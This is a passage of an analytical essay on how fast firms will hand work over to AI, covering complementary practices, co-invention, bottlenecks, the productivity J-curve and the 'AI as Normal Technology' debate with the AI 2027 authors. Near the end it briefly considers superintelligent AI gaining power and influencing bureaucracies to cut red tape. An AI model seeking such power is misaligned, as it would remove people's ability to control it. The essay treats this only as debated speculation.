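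As Brynjolfsson and Hitt retell the story, the new system at first fell well short of managers' expectations. Workers had kept some of their old practices, though they did not mean to obstruct the new system, and the new machines were flexible enough to be run much like the old ones. One worker explained that the key to productivity was to avoid stopping the machine to change products. That was good advice for the old equipment, but on the new machines it wasted the flexibility that MacroMed had paid for and filled the plant with half-finished goods.

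Management eventually moved the equipment to what Brynjolfsson and Hitt call a "greenfield" site, with hand-picked young employees who knew little about the old practices. Productivity rose so much that managers ordered all the factory windows painted black to keep competitors from looking in. MIT Sloan Management Review reports that the firm also cut waste, employed fewer people, responded faster and halted the decline in its market share.

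The same kind of equipment gave disappointing results with the old habits and worked well without them, as the theory predicts. But management changed who worked there as well as the practices, and hand-picked employees might do better anywhere. It also seems that retraining could have corrected the worker's advice about changeovers. The evidence comes from one plant, studied by people who were developing a tool for this problem.

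Some firms never had to pass through a loss. Baxter, a supplier to hospitals, built a system that let them order electronically, at first only to save on data entry. A large hospital could generate 50,000 purchase orders a year, and each cost an estimated 25 to 35 dollars for Baxter's sales representatives to write out by hand. The electronic orders gave Baxter data on each hospital's stock, and it gradually took over designing stockrooms and refilling shelves. The system cost 30 million dollars to build and about 3 million a year to run, and it saved 10 to 15 million a year. Baxter's practices were complementary too, since automatic refilling was worth little without electronic orders, but the first step was useful alone and made the second possible. Whether a given firm's first steps with AI will resemble Baxter's or MacroMed's cannot be predicted from the theory and has to be found out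 case by case.

### Co-invention

Another reason for delay is that firms cannot buy the whole change ready-made. Users of a general technology have to adapt it to their own business, work that the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Shane Greenstein named co-invention in a 1996 study of business computing. *From the firm- to the application-level* (Castellacci, 2026) summarizes the study. Turning a general capability into a working application took substantial inventive effort, and tools on the market could do little to reduce it because it depended on knowledge of the user's own processes, industry and data. More complex and unusual applications took more effort, so the same technology spread fast in some settings and slowly in others.

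Castellacci's example for AI is the accounting and consulting firm KPMG. In 2025 it took an AI assistant that the software company SAP sells to anyone, including KPMG's competitors, and applied it to KPMG's own records of moving clients from one software system to another, including 200,000 pages of internal documentation. KPMG's work was to judge which of three million documents were worth giving to the assistant, and it did not train a model. Coding errors fell by half, and consultants reported saving about ninety minutes a day.

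These results come from a World Economic Forum collection of documented successes, so they probably overstate how well the technology usually works, but they do show that co-invention can be quick. AI might also do the document sorting itself, so KPMG's kind of co-invention is unlikely to cause a delay of decades. Co-invention is slower for an insurer working out which refusals customers will accept from software, because the insurer learns only when customers complain or leave.

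Co-invention and complementarity can each occur without the other. Co-invention is the work a firm must do to make a change, even one that is profitable immediately. Complementarity means that the value of one change depends on others, even if the firm could copy them all from a manual. The task is hardest when both are large, because the firm must invent several practices of its own and cannot tell from any one of them whether the set will work.

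### How a bottleneck differs

A bottleneck is a slow step that limits a whole process. If a claims department can read 200 claims a day, decide 50 and pay 100, it settles 50 a day. Using agents to read claims faster would leave that total at 50, while using agents that decide 500 a day would raise it to 100, because payment would then be the limit.

A bottleneck also passes the formal test for complementarity, because extra capacity at one step is worth more when the other steps have spare capacity. But a firm with a bottleneck can usually improve one step at a time, speeding up the slowest step, seeing the gain and then looking for the next. The department with three practices cannot do this, because whichever change it makes first loses money. A firm with a bottleneck faces the same problem only when several steps are equally slow and it must speed up all of them before anything improves.

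Bottlenecks and complementarities should also affect firms differently. A firm that uses AI away from its bottleneck should see little change beyond the cost of the software. For example, a programming team gains little if its AI writes code faster than colleagues can review it. A firm that has adopted only some of a set of complementary practices like MacroMed's may do worse than one that has changed nothing. So when firms report that AI has made no difference, a bottleneck is at least as plausible an explanation as complementarity.

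The need to change many practices at once and bottlenecks outside the firm have different remedies. Managers who coordinate better can introduce a whole set of practices together, but they cannot make a regulator or a builder work faster. A bottleneck outside the firm would support the claim that the handover will be slow, but through Premise 4 rather than Premise 2.

### Why the theory gives no number of years

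The inequality does not include time. The table would be the same whether the claims department went from 100 to 140 in three months or in thirty years. How long the move takes depends on how quickly the firm can find the right combination and carry out the changes, and on whether it can make them together.

Finding the right combination of practices could in principle take very long. Ten practices that a firm either has or lacks can be combined in 1,024 ways, and a firm that tried each combination for three months would need 256 years. No firm searches that blindly. A thousand firms could test nearly all the combinations in a single quarter if each tried a different one and published the result, but a firm that finds a good combination has a reason to hide it from competitors, as MacroMed did when it blacked out its factory windows.

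When managers coordinate a change, most of the gain can come at once, as in the last step of the example. The economy may still change gradually, because firms take that step at different times. *Change and Complementarities in the New Competitive Landscape*, a survey of European firms between 1992 and 1996, found widespread but not revolutionary change in their structures, processes and boundaries. This finding is consistent with firms reorganizing at different times, but also with most of them avoiding the larger change altogether.

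Better technology can remove the initial loss. Suppose improved agents add 12 to profit in every combination that includes them. Agents alone now bring the department to 102, agents with one other change to 107, and all three to 152. If the firm starts with the agents, every step raises profit, so a manager who changes one thing at a time still reaches the best arrangement. Milgrom and Roberts reached a similar conclusion in 1990 with a model in which the falling price of IT moved firms from mass production to flexible manufacturing. This counts against Premise 4, that better AI does not by itself speed up the other changes, but only where the improvement raises profit before the firm has reorganized. If managers read every file with the same care however accurate the agents become, the firm does not get most of the 12.

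A new firm has no profit of 100 to lose and no habits to unlearn, so it can adopt all three practices on its first day if it knows which ones it needs. An existing firm can gain some of this advantage by opening a separate site, as MacroMed did.

But some complementary practices belong to other firms. When Procter & Gamble wanted to use shops' checkout data to restock them every day, the retailers had to send the data and accept automatic invoices, and both sides had to give up the promotional discounts that had led shops to stockpile. A new insurer that runs entirely on agents would face the same difficulty with garages that still send estimates as photos of handwritten notes.

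## The productivity J-curve

Suppose an insurer takes ten claims handlers off their usual work for a year to redesign how claims move through the department. Its accounts for that year will include ten salaries, fewer settled claims and no entry for the new process, although the insurer expects to use it for years. If many firms do this at once, official statistics will understate the country's productivity. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) models this understatement and the overstatement that follows once firms put their new processes to use. This matters for the argument that firms will be slow to hand over to AI, because people often take flat productivity figures as a sign that firms have hardly begun to change.

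### How the errors arise

Statisticians calculate TFP growth by subtracting the growth of labour and capital, each weighted by its share of income, from the growth of output. Intangibles distort the measurement of both output and inputs.

True output is counted output plus *I*, the value of the intangibles that firms build in a year. When *I* grows, statisticians miss output growth of about *i* times the growth rate of *I*, where *i* is the ratio of *I* to counted output. They do count the hours and machines used to build the intangibles, so they underestimate TFP growth by the same amount.

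On the input side, let *U* be the stock of intangible capital and *u* the share of output that it earns. Once firms use this capital, it helps to produce goods and services that statisticians do count. If it were machinery, they would subtract its income share times its growth before calling the remainder TFP. They subtract nothing for *U*, and so overestimate TFP growth by *u* times the growth rate of *U*. Putting the two together,

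measured TFP growth = true TFP growth − *i* × (growth of *I*) + *u* × (growth of *U*)

This matches the formula in the 2018 paper. In its symbols, *i* is *zI*/*Y* and *u* is *rK*/*Y*, where *Y* is counted output, *z* is the price of intangible investment, *K* is the stock of intangible capital and *r* is what a unit of that stock earns in a year.

The following figures are invented. True TFP growth is 1.5 per cent in both years.

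| | Early year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| Uncounted investment | 2% of output, growing by 50% | flat |
| Effect on measured growth | −1 point | none |
| Uncounted capital | not yet in use | earns 4% of output, growing by 25% |
| Effect on measured growth | none | +1 point |
| Measured TFP growth | 0.5% | 2.5% |

Anyone who saw only the last row would conclude that technical progress had sped up fivefold, even though it had not changed. Plotted over time, the error dips below zero and then rises above it, roughly in the shape of a J. The name comes from international trade, where a fall in a country's currency can first worsen its trade balance and then improve it.

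When Brynjolfsson and colleagues revised the paper in 2020, they measured *I* against all output, counted and uncounted, and called the resulting share η. Measured growth then differs from true growth by

(1 − η) × *u* × (growth of *U*) − η × (growth of *I* − measured TFP growth)

With shares this small, the refinement hardly matters. The shortfall in the early year comes to 0.97 points instead of 1.

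The formula multiplies uncounted investment's share of output by the growth rate of that investment, which gives the year's increase in it as a fraction of output. Uncounted investment therefore lowers measured growth only while it is rising. If firms spent the same large sum on redesign every year, measured output would be too low, but its growth would not be.

To apply the model to real data, the authors also had to allow for the fact that statisticians usually compute capital's income share as whatever labour does not receive, which misstates it when there are intangibles. With that correction, the 2018 version gives, for each type of capital,

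true growth − measured growth = (counted investment ÷ output) × (uncounted dollars per counted dollar) × (growth of investment − growth of capital)

Official figures understate TFP growth when investment grows faster than the capital stock, and overstate it when investment grows more slowly. Statisticians can measure everything in this formula except how many dollars of uncounted investment accompany each counted dollar.

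### What share prices imply

"The Productivity J-Curve" uses stock market values to estimate uncounted investment. If every dollar a company spends on computers comes with further spending on training and new processes, investors who understand this will value the company at more than the computers cost. Across many companies, a regression of market value on counted assets should therefore give a coefficient above 1 for any asset that comes with uncounted ones. If each dollar of research and development (R&D) brings another dollar of uncounted investment, the coefficient is 2.

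For American listed companies between 1961 and 2017, the first version of the paper put the coefficient for R&D between 1.85 and 2.98, depending on what else the regression included, and the coefficient for total assets very close to 1. The paper had no comparable company data on software and hardware, so it tried a range of values, guided by a 2002 study that found about 12 dollars of market value for each dollar of computer capital, with a standard error of 4. The main case used 10, which implies nine uncounted dollars for every counted one.

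R&D caused almost no error in measured TFP growth, although firms spend heavily on it, because the spending had grown steadily for decades. Hardware had a visible J-curve and seemed to have entered its second half. Hardware investment had slowed by 2016, and the paper's first version estimates that this made measured TFP growth about 0.2 percentage points too high. Software was still in the dip, which made measured growth 0.86 percentage points too low at the end of 2016.

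Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) estimate that TFP at the end of 2017 was 15.9 per cent higher than the official figure, after adjusting for the intangibles that came with hardware and software. Their 2018 draft, which also included R&D, put the gap at 22 per cent, so revisions removed more than a quarter of it.

Even a gap of this size did not explain the slowdown in American productivity growth. In the 2020 revision, adjusted TFP was already 11.3 per cent above the official level at the end of 2004, so the adjustment added only about 0.3 points a year to growth over the next thirteen years. Measured annual TFP growth had fallen by about 1.2 points between 1995–2004 and 2005–2017. In the first version, adjusted growth slowed by more than official growth, because uncounted investment had also grown quickly in the 1990s.

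The authors also estimated how much of the slowdown AI could explain. American GDP grew by 2.17 per cent a year in 2010–2017, against 2.72 per cent in 2000–2007, and they converted the difference into 107 billion dollars of output in 2017. Companies invested between 26 and 39 billion dollars in AI in 2016, so to explain the whole gap, each recorded dollar would have had to come with between 2.7 and 4.1 dollars of uncounted investment. They thought this plausible for 2017 but not for earlier years, when firms had invested far less in AI. Even so, the calculation is generous to the AI explanation, because by the model's own formula an extra 107 billion dollars a year of uncounted investment would lower growth only in the year it began. To keep growth down, that investment would have to rise by 107 billion dollars every year. The 2020 revision called AI's effects "small but growing", a judgement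 about the machine learning of the 2010s, before firms could buy language models.

The method depends on share prices being right. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, divide a share's price into a part justified by future earnings and a part based on the hope of selling to someone else. They warn that a gap between a share's price and its estimated worth does not prove a bubble, because the estimate may have left out intangibles. Conversely, the J-curve method counts such a gap as hidden capital when some of it may be a bubble. In the first version, the yearly coefficients for R&D rose and fell with share valuations in general, though the know-how itself is unlikely to have done so. Wang and Chen judge that by May 2026 AI was a real technological revolution with bubbles in some parts of the market. An estimate of AI's intangibles from current share prices would include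 those bubbles.

In the newest study, *The Productivity J-Curve from an International Perspective*, Bounfour, Edamura and colleagues (2026) ran similar regressions on listed firms in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan for 2006–2020, and estimated the coefficient for software instead of assuming it. They found that official figures understated US TFP growth by up to 1.4 points because of software, and by 1.6 points in 2019 when they added R&D and organizational capital. The error from software stayed below 0.4 points for most of the period in Germany and Britain, and was close to zero in France and Japan.

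Bounfour and colleagues conclude that European and Japanese firms were more reluctant to spend on reorganization. They may be right, but high American share prices would produce the same pattern. They also estimated each firm's software from its industry average, and applied Japan's ratio of software subscriptions to overheads to all five countries. Where a country's coefficient was below 1, they replaced it with the whole-sample figure, though setting it to 1 did not change their conclusions. Because the data end in 2020, the estimate covers ordinary software much more than the AI that firms have bought since.

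### Losses in American factories

In the model, firms that reorganize give up measured output to build an unmeasured asset, so the loss exists only in the statistics. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a later study that Brynjolfsson worked on, finds real losses. It links two Census Bureau surveys of manufacturers, covering 2017 and 2021, to other official records of the firms' performance. The surveys covered AI such as machine vision, speech recognition and software for scheduling, maintenance and sales forecasts. A companion paper, *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026), reports that only 22.8 per cent of plants used any AI in 2021.

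Plants that used more AI were less productive at first. An increase of one standard deviation in McElheran and colleagues' index of AI use was associated with 1.33 per cent lower total factor productivity, after controlling for many features of the plant. They then tried to isolate the causal effect by looking at businesses whose decision to adopt AI depended on whether they had the expertise, and found a productivity loss of about 44 per cent. They warn that this figure does not apply to firms that would have adopted AI anyway. It is so large that the method may also be picking up some other difference between plants with and without the expertise.

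Some of the 1.33 per cent could be the accounting error, since these plants were presumably building intangibles too. But the team also found physical signs of disruption. Plants using AI held more half-finished goods, bought more robots and shed workers. Older plants fared worst, and about half of their productivity loss was associated with dropping useful management practices, such as routine performance reviews and standard ways of dealing with production problems. This fits the J-curve model badly, because a plant that drops a useful routine runs down its intangible capital without creating a hidden asset to offset the loss.

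The results improve with time. Between 2017 and 2021, an increase of one standard deviation in AI use was associated with roughly 2 per cent higher growth in labour productivity (output per hour of work) at younger plants. Greater AI use was also associated with employment growth of 0.8 per cent at firms of all ages, while employment in the sector fell by 1.5 per cent. These results cover only surviving firms, so they overstate AI's benefits if the firms it hurt most had closed. The surveys did not record when each plant adopted AI, so the researchers could not tell how long the losses lasted. An earlier draft of *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* offered "causal evidence" of a J-curve, but the abstract of the December 2025 draft, still marked preliminary, makes no such claim.

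Within firms that used AI at some plants, the plants without it had about 40 per cent higher labour productivity. This estimate comes from the same causal method the team used to find the 44 per cent loss, and it deserves the same caution. If it is even partly right, a study of single plants overstates the firm's overall loss.

The study supports the slow argument with evidence that partial reorganization can hurt firms, which is consistent with the theory of complementary practices. It is weaker evidence for a lag of decades, because the early adopters that survived were growing faster than other manufacturers within about four years. However, language models have since overtaken the kind of AI they used.

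### The dispute over 2025 and 2026

American labour productivity has recently grown faster, but economists disagree about how much of the increase is real and whether AI contributed. In February 2026 Brynjolfsson estimated that productivity grew by about 2.7 per cent in 2025, nearly double the average of the previous decade. According to The Decoder, he argued that the country was moving from the investment phase of the J-curve into a "harvest phase". The Economist estimated growth of 1.9 per cent for the same year, just under the long-run average, in an article carried by The Nightly as *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*. The article added that output had outgrown employment by two percentage points or more in nearly a third of the years since 1950.

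Syverson has been more cautious than his co-author. In a paper for the Economic Innovation Group (2026), an American policy organization, he puts labour productivity growth at about 2.2 per cent a year since mid-2022, against 1.5 per cent in the 2010s. The acceleration began when AI investment was still small, so AI is unlikely to have started it alone, though it may be contributing now. He also found that sectors using more AI had a larger rise in their contribution to productivity growth, but the relationship was weak enough to be chance. Retail had a big gain despite using little AI, and excluding it more than doubles the correlation, though Syverson acknowledges that doing so is risky. He thinks it is too early to say with much precision where AI is on its J-curve.

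The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, reaches a less optimistic result. Its paper *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* attributes all of the recent pickup in TFP growth to slower growth in labour input, leaving technology's contribution slightly negative. Capital growth also slowed, which CSIS finds hard to reconcile with firms investing heavily in technology that makes workers more productive, unless the statistics miss a great deal of intangible capital.

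In the model, the harvest is the period when official statistics exaggerate TFP growth. If Brynjolfsson is right about a harvest, part of the measured gain is the return on work that firms did earlier, and the true improvement is smaller than it looks. A harvest also requires uncounted investment to have slowed relative to the capital stock, yet spending on AI is still climbing. Wang and Chen cite a Goldman Sachs estimate of about 765 billion dollars for AI-related capital spending in 2026, rising to 1.6 trillion by 2031. Much of that will go into data centres and may not track what an insurer spends on redesigning its claims department. But if uncounted spending rises along with counted spending, as the method assumes, AI should still be in the dip, and any harvest in 2025 is more likely to have come from older software.

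### What flat productivity can prove

The J-curve model does not specify how many years productivity will be understated. The understatement lasts as long as uncounted investment grows faster than the capital stock, which might be two years or forty. Syverson reports that it could last well beyond a decade for other technologies, and a defender of the slow argument might take this as a reason to expect a long wait. But a long dip can occur even when individual projects are short. Software's J-curve began in the 1990s and was still in its dip in 2017, and it would look the same if every project took eighteen months and firms kept starting more of them.

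In this model, flat productivity does not prove that firms are handing over slowly. While firms are building intangibles, faster reorganization lowers measured productivity growth. In the early year of the example, uncounted investment grew by 50 per cent and reduced measured growth by one percentage point. If it had doubled, the reduction would have been two points. An economy in which firms were rushing to rebuild their departments around AI agents could therefore have lower measured productivity growth for a time than one in which they were doing nothing.

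We would also expect flat productivity figures if AI were of little use, or if firms bought it and changed nothing else. Syverson is right that slow measured growth does not rule out an effect from AI, but it does not show that there is a hidden one. If each disappointing year counts as further evidence of invisible investment, the J-curve claim cannot be tested.

The J-curve can hide only a limited amount of growth. To conceal one point of growth a year for five years, uncounted investment must rise by 1 per cent of output every year, ending 5 per cent of output above where it began. In the American economy of 2017, which had a GDP of 19.5 trillion dollars, that would be about 975 billion dollars a year, or the full-time work of nearly five million people at 200,000 dollars each. A modest gain from AI could go unmeasured for a long time, but a very large one could do so only if millions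 of people were redesigning work, and their effort would show up in time sheets, training budgets and consultants' invoices. A survey asking firms how many hours their staff spend on redesign would help a great deal in settling whether this is happening. If the hours are few, the J-curve cannot explain flat productivity.

The two explanations also predict different things over time. If firms are building something useful, those that started early should eventually pull ahead of similar firms that started late, as the surviving manufacturers seem to have done. If AI is of little use, the early starters will have spent money and gained nothing. The J-curve model also predicts that when spending on redesign levels off, measured growth will recover and then overshoot. If spending levelled off and productivity stayed flat for several more years, the J-curve explanation would have failed.

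Even if the productivity question were settled, handover to AI would still have to be measured separately. At an insurer, for example, one could count the claims paid or refused without anyone opening the file, and check who last changed the rules for deciding claims.

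## The "AI as normal technology" case

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor forecast that AI will take decades to transform the economy, though the history of the electric motor, the theory of complementary practices and flat productivity figures do not establish how many years firms will need to adapt. They made the case in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025, and restated it in a guide for readers of their newsletter of the same name. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so by "normal" they do not mean minor.

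The claim that AI is normal technology is a description, a prediction and a prescription. The description is that today's AI is a tool that people can control. The prediction is that this will remain true for the foreseeable future while AI's effects build up gradually. The prescription is that people should treat AI as they treat other powerful technologies. In the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor call their view as much a prescription as a prediction, and the prescriptive part makes it harder to test. If insurers let AI set their claims rules by 2030, the prediction would have failed, but Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that the insurers had ignored their advice.

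### Four stages between a method and its effects

Narayanan and Kapoor adapted their framework from the theory of how innovations spread. They divide development into methods and applications, and diffusion into early adoption and adaptation. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, illustrates most of the sequence with legal research. A developer trains a better language model, a company uses it to improve a legal research tool, and then someone has to persuade large numbers of law firms to adopt the tool. Adaptation would come next, since a firm that bills by the hour loses money by finishing its research sooner unless it also changes how it charges. Narayanan uses software examples in *AI as Normal Technology*, his slides for a World Bank conference. Language models are the method, an AI code editor is the application, early adopters make simple apps with AI, and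 adaptation brings "extreme personalization", presumably programs made to suit one person.

The essay argues that each stage has its own speed limit, but it spends little time on methods. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, an AI Futures Project reply by the blogger Scott Alexander and others behind the scenario *AI 2027*, calls methods the key point of disagreement and finds it odd that they are "something of a sideshow" in the essay. Narayanan and Kapoor do name two limits on methods. First, researchers crowd around popular ideas. The field neglected neural networks for decades, and a study of more than a billion citations found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in subjects that publish more papers. Second, AI may have to run experiments on people and organizations to learn what humans do not yet know, and societies will restrict such experiments.

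Companies then have to turn methods into products, and test scores are a poor guide to whether a product will work. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10 per cent on the American bar exam, but the essay argues that this reveals little about its ability to practise law, because the exam rewards recall and leaves out skills that are hard to test. Where mistakes could have serious consequences, developers also have to learn from cautious trials in the real world. *Lab vs. Life*, Steve Newman's analysis of the essay for Second Thoughts, compares AlphaZero with Waymo's self-driving cars. AlphaZero became better at chess than any human after three hours of playing against itself, while Waymo's cars have taken about twenty years to develop because their developers had to test each stage on the road.

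Products also need knowledge that firms have never written down. An experienced claims handler may know which garages pad their estimates and which customers will complain if a refusal arrives by email. An AI trained on the insurer's manuals will not have this information.

Once a product exists, people have to learn what it is good for and change their habits. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with the dial-up internet of the 1990s. Most households could not afford a computer at first, so people got some experience at work or at a friend's house before they went online at home, and they learned more as prices fell and websites multiplied. AI companies now deliver a new capability to everyone at once, so people must keep deciding whether to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor originally attributed the feeling that AI was spreading uniquely fast to a cognitive bias. They now think they were wrong and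 that the feeling has a real cause, though they think instant deployment has made diffusion only slightly faster.

New models can add to what users have to learn. When users complained that a new ChatGPT model had lost the "personality" of GPT-4, Narayanan called such changes a "whole new switching cost", according to O'Reilly, the technology publisher. If an insurer's staff have learned where one model tends to go wrong, they have to start again when a better model with different faults replaces it. Rapid improvement could therefore slow this stage, at least for firms that need to know their tools well.

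Safety concerns also slow adoption where mistakes are serious. For example, a sepsis-prediction tool from the software company Epic seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Laws such as the European Union's strict requirements for high-risk AI slow adoption further.

Adaptation is the slowest stage because it depends on organizations, professions and governments changing their structures and rules, often together. Narayanan and Kapoor expect individual users to change slowly but predictably, but they are much less sure about institutions. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the drawbacks of not modernizing it have become obvious, and no single user can fix that by learning faster. Insurers would face a similar problem with a standard format for repair estimates, because garages gain little from using it until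 most insurers accept it, and insurers gain little from accepting it until most garages use it.

AI companies have begun to take responsibility for these later stages. OpenAI sends engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere, where they work directly with farmers on personalized pesticide advice. Narayanan and Kapoor think this shows developers reluctantly accepting that success depends on building products and helping people use them. The example also suggests that developers can speed up adoption if they are willing to pay for it, which the essay's comparison with earlier technologies does not rule out.

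### Limits outside the system

Narayanan and Kapoor defend Premise 4 by pointing to limits outside the AI system. They argue that even an AI that improved its own technical design would not change those limits.

Suppose a new method takes twenty years to change an industry, with five years going on development and fifteen on adoption and adaptation. If AI made development instantaneous, the industry would still need fifteen years. More generally, let *T* be the total time, *d* the share of it that development takes, and *k* the factor by which AI speeds development up. The new total is

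*T* × (1 − *d* + *d*/*k*)

which can never fall below *T* × (1 − *d*), however large *k* becomes. The numbers are invented and real stages overlap, but the formula makes clear what the argument needs. Most of the time must lie outside development, and AI must be unable to shorten that part. If AI also halved the time for adoption and adaptation, the fifteen years would become seven and a half.

An AI agent could overcome some limits that lie outside a system's design. The handler's knowledge of dishonest garages is not in the model, but an agent with permission could read ten years of her decisions and ask her about the odd ones. A year-long regulatory pilot would still take a year, however good the agent. The argument is therefore strong for limits like the pilot, but its strength for limits like the handler's knowledge depends on how well agents can do such work and whether firms let them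 try.

Narayanan and Kapoor also write that many of these limits *should* be external. People choose to keep some of them, such as a rule that a licensed person must sign off on a refusal. Better AI cannot remove such a rule on its own, but it can change how much people want to keep it, especially if the signature comes to look like a formality.

The argument also applies only to those who have to reorganize. In May 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor replied to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepted their account of slow effects on jobs but thought AI's risks called for extraordinary government action. They rejected such action as too costly but agreed that AI might upset the balance between attackers and defenders. They noted that their case for slow economic change does not apply to attackers, who can do harm without going through the slow process of organizational adoption. A legitimate newcomer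 with little to reorganize might also avoid some of the delay.

### Why new models should not change one's view

Interest in the essay surged after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, apparently because the model had disappointed people. Narayanan and Kapoor told their new supporters that they might have misunderstood the thesis, which is that AI's effects will come slowly even if its capabilities advance rapidly. Neither a weak model nor a breakthrough the next day would therefore be evidence about whether the thesis is correct.

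Narayanan and Kapoor regard GPT-5 as an example of developers turning from models to products. GPT-5 chose automatically when to "think", and use of the feature rose dramatically from below 1 per cent of ChatGPT's users on any given day. The low figure supports their point that "deployment is not diffusion", but the rise complicates the lesson. Users did not have to learn when to pick a thinking model, because OpenAI redesigned the product to choose for them. What looked like a human learning curve was partly a fault in the software, which OpenAI fixed with a single release.

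The same distinction lies behind their objection to a popular chart showing that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months. The chart compares ChatGPT with social networks, which are of little use until other people join, and with services such as Spotify, which was invitation-only at first. Two months is also too short for people to rearrange their work. One commenter on AI as Normal Technology accepted these points but thought the paper underestimated diffusion, because AI companies' recurring revenue had grown faster than almost any before it. Revenue is better evidence than a count of users, because customers are less likely to keep paying for something they tried out of curiosity, but it doesn't show whether a firm has changed its procedures.

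New models are harder to disregard if the essay claims that capabilities themselves depend on slow deployment. As Newman reads it, researchers can improve AI in many fields only with feedback from real use, so each advance has to wait for the last one to spread. Narayanan and Kapoor apply this to "strong AGI" in a joint statement with the *AI 2027* authors, which Asterisk published in November 2025. They expect strong AGI to come from a feedback loop with the real world, which would limit the pace, and not from a laboratory. If AI improved very quickly without much real-world use, that would count against the claim about feedback, but the separate claim that firms adopt AI slowly could still be true.

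Evidence already casts some doubt on the joint statement's prediction that, before strong AGI, AI would mostly be a tool and would not be able to operate by itself for long periods. In May 2026 Narayanan, Kapoor and three colleagues examined Google's claim that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about 900 dollars. They were sceptical because the prompt ran to thousands of lines, and Google had not released the code or checked whether the agents had copied existing work. Yet they accepted that it added to "mounting evidence" that agents can work on certain kinds of tasks for very long periods with little or no help. Building software is one of the easier cases for an agent, since it needs no customers or regulators, but the evidence does reduce the range of tasks for which they can say that AI is only a tool.

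Narayanan and Kapoor are developing a project called HAL to detect when agents cross capability thresholds that matter in the real world. They write that their claims about non-technical barriers will then face a much harder test. A very capable model would make it possible to test the slow forecast, but would not by itself refute it. If firms with such a model still took many years to change, the forecast would look much stronger than it does now.

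They make a larger concession in a footnote to the guide, which is that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Their main position is that recursive self-improvement would not lead to superintelligence, because better technical design cannot overcome the external bottlenecks to building and deploying powerful AI. In the O'Reilly interview, Narayanan doubted that it would be an exception to the usual patterns. But they also expect that if they are wrong, they will be wrong "wholesale", so even someone who accepts their framework has good reason to follow the evidence on self-improvement inside AI laboratories.

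### The exchange with critics

The two camps agree on more than their reputations suggest, and both accept something close to Premise 4 for the AI of 2025. In the joint statement, the *AI 2027* team accepted that AI is normal technology until strong AGI, with industries slowly handing over tasks as they come to trust the systems and build the interfaces and workflows they need, though a footnote adds that AI might stop being normal somewhat earlier. The two sides disagree about systems that can learn, adapt and coordinate as well as the best people, and about how soon anyone will build them. At the time of the statement, three members of the *AI 2027* team gave median dates between 2030 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next fifty years.

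Alexander and his co-authors argue that the essay looks at the wrong adopters. The essay based its case for slow diffusion partly on about fifty uses of machine learning to make predictions about individuals, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend, where most organizations still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. The critics say that the most aggressive adopters will determine the speed of diffusion, and that language models have bypassed these cautious institutions. They cite a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, often without their hospitals having decided to adopt it.

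Narayanan and Kapoor consider such figures misleading, because most tasks are mundane even in high-risk professions. They cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12 per cent of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year before. This figure presumably differs so much from the earlier one because the surveys asked different doctors different questions. Both sides could be right about what they describe. A doctor who asks ChatGPT to look for mistakes in her treatment plan has adopted AI without her hospital adapting to it, and she still makes the decision. The critics' point is stronger in industries where customers can easily switch to firms that adopt AI aggressively, which patients often cannot do.

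The critics' second argument is that a few actors, above all the AI laboratories, matter far more than the rest. Laboratories face little regulation, their staff are skilled at using AI, and nothing in particular prevents them from using the latest model immediately. If they achieve superintelligence, the critics expect it to help overcome the remaining bottlenecks, for instance by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. Narayanan and Kapoor respond by distinguishing capability, which they expect to keep increasing indefinitely, from power, the ability to change one's environment. They would rely on keeping capable systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power. That answers the red tape example only if officials and managers continue to withhold that power, which the distinction cannot guarantee.

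The critics also doubt that learning from the world has to be slow. They argue that teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, so the two decades that self-driving cars have taken may reflect inefficient learning. They see no reason why future AI should learn less efficiently than people. Narayanan and Kapoor chose not to answer point by point because they felt that Alexander had mostly talked past them. The driving example weakens the essay's case for a speed limit on applications, and perhaps on how fast AI can learn an office's unwritten habits, which new employees also learn in months. It has little bearing on adaptation, because even an AI that learns quickly has to wait for garages to agree on a format.

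Newman raises two objections in Second Thoughts, although he thinks history supports the essay. Earlier technologies forced firms to restructure jobs, but AI may be flexible enough to adapt to existing ones. Nimble start-ups, lightly regulated countries or companies that disregard the rules, as Uber disregarded taxi laws, could also out-compete more careful competitors. The essay's answer to the second objection is that safety concerns will continue to limit the pace through law, liability and customers' preferences, and that poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. This answer is plausible for a start-up that pays thousands of fraudulent claims, but it does not cover one whose AI makes fewer mistakes than its rivals' staff.

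The objection that AI can fit into existing jobs challenges Premise 3, that AI needs complementary changes. An agent that reads photographed estimates, uses the old claims system and follows the old approval rules would require far less reorganization than the electric motor did. The insurer could hand over many tasks without redesigning the department, though it might miss the larger gains from doing so.

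Another common reaction is that the thesis is nearly a tautology, since AI obviously affects the economy only when people use it. Narayanan and Kapoor readily accept this description and call theirs a very weak claim. They think it is worth stating because people who expect superintelligence reject it, and because two contradictory worldviews can each seem obvious to those who hold them.

The reply defends the causal framework but not the forecast. It may be almost a truism that AI has to pass through four stages before it changes the economy, but it does not follow that this will take decades, because how long each stage lasts is an empirical question. The *AI 2027* team complains that it could not get Narayanan and Kapoor to commit to a date. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that detailed scenarios make sense only within their opponents' worldview, and say they are themselves concrete where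 they think they can be. They expected 2027 to look much like 2025.

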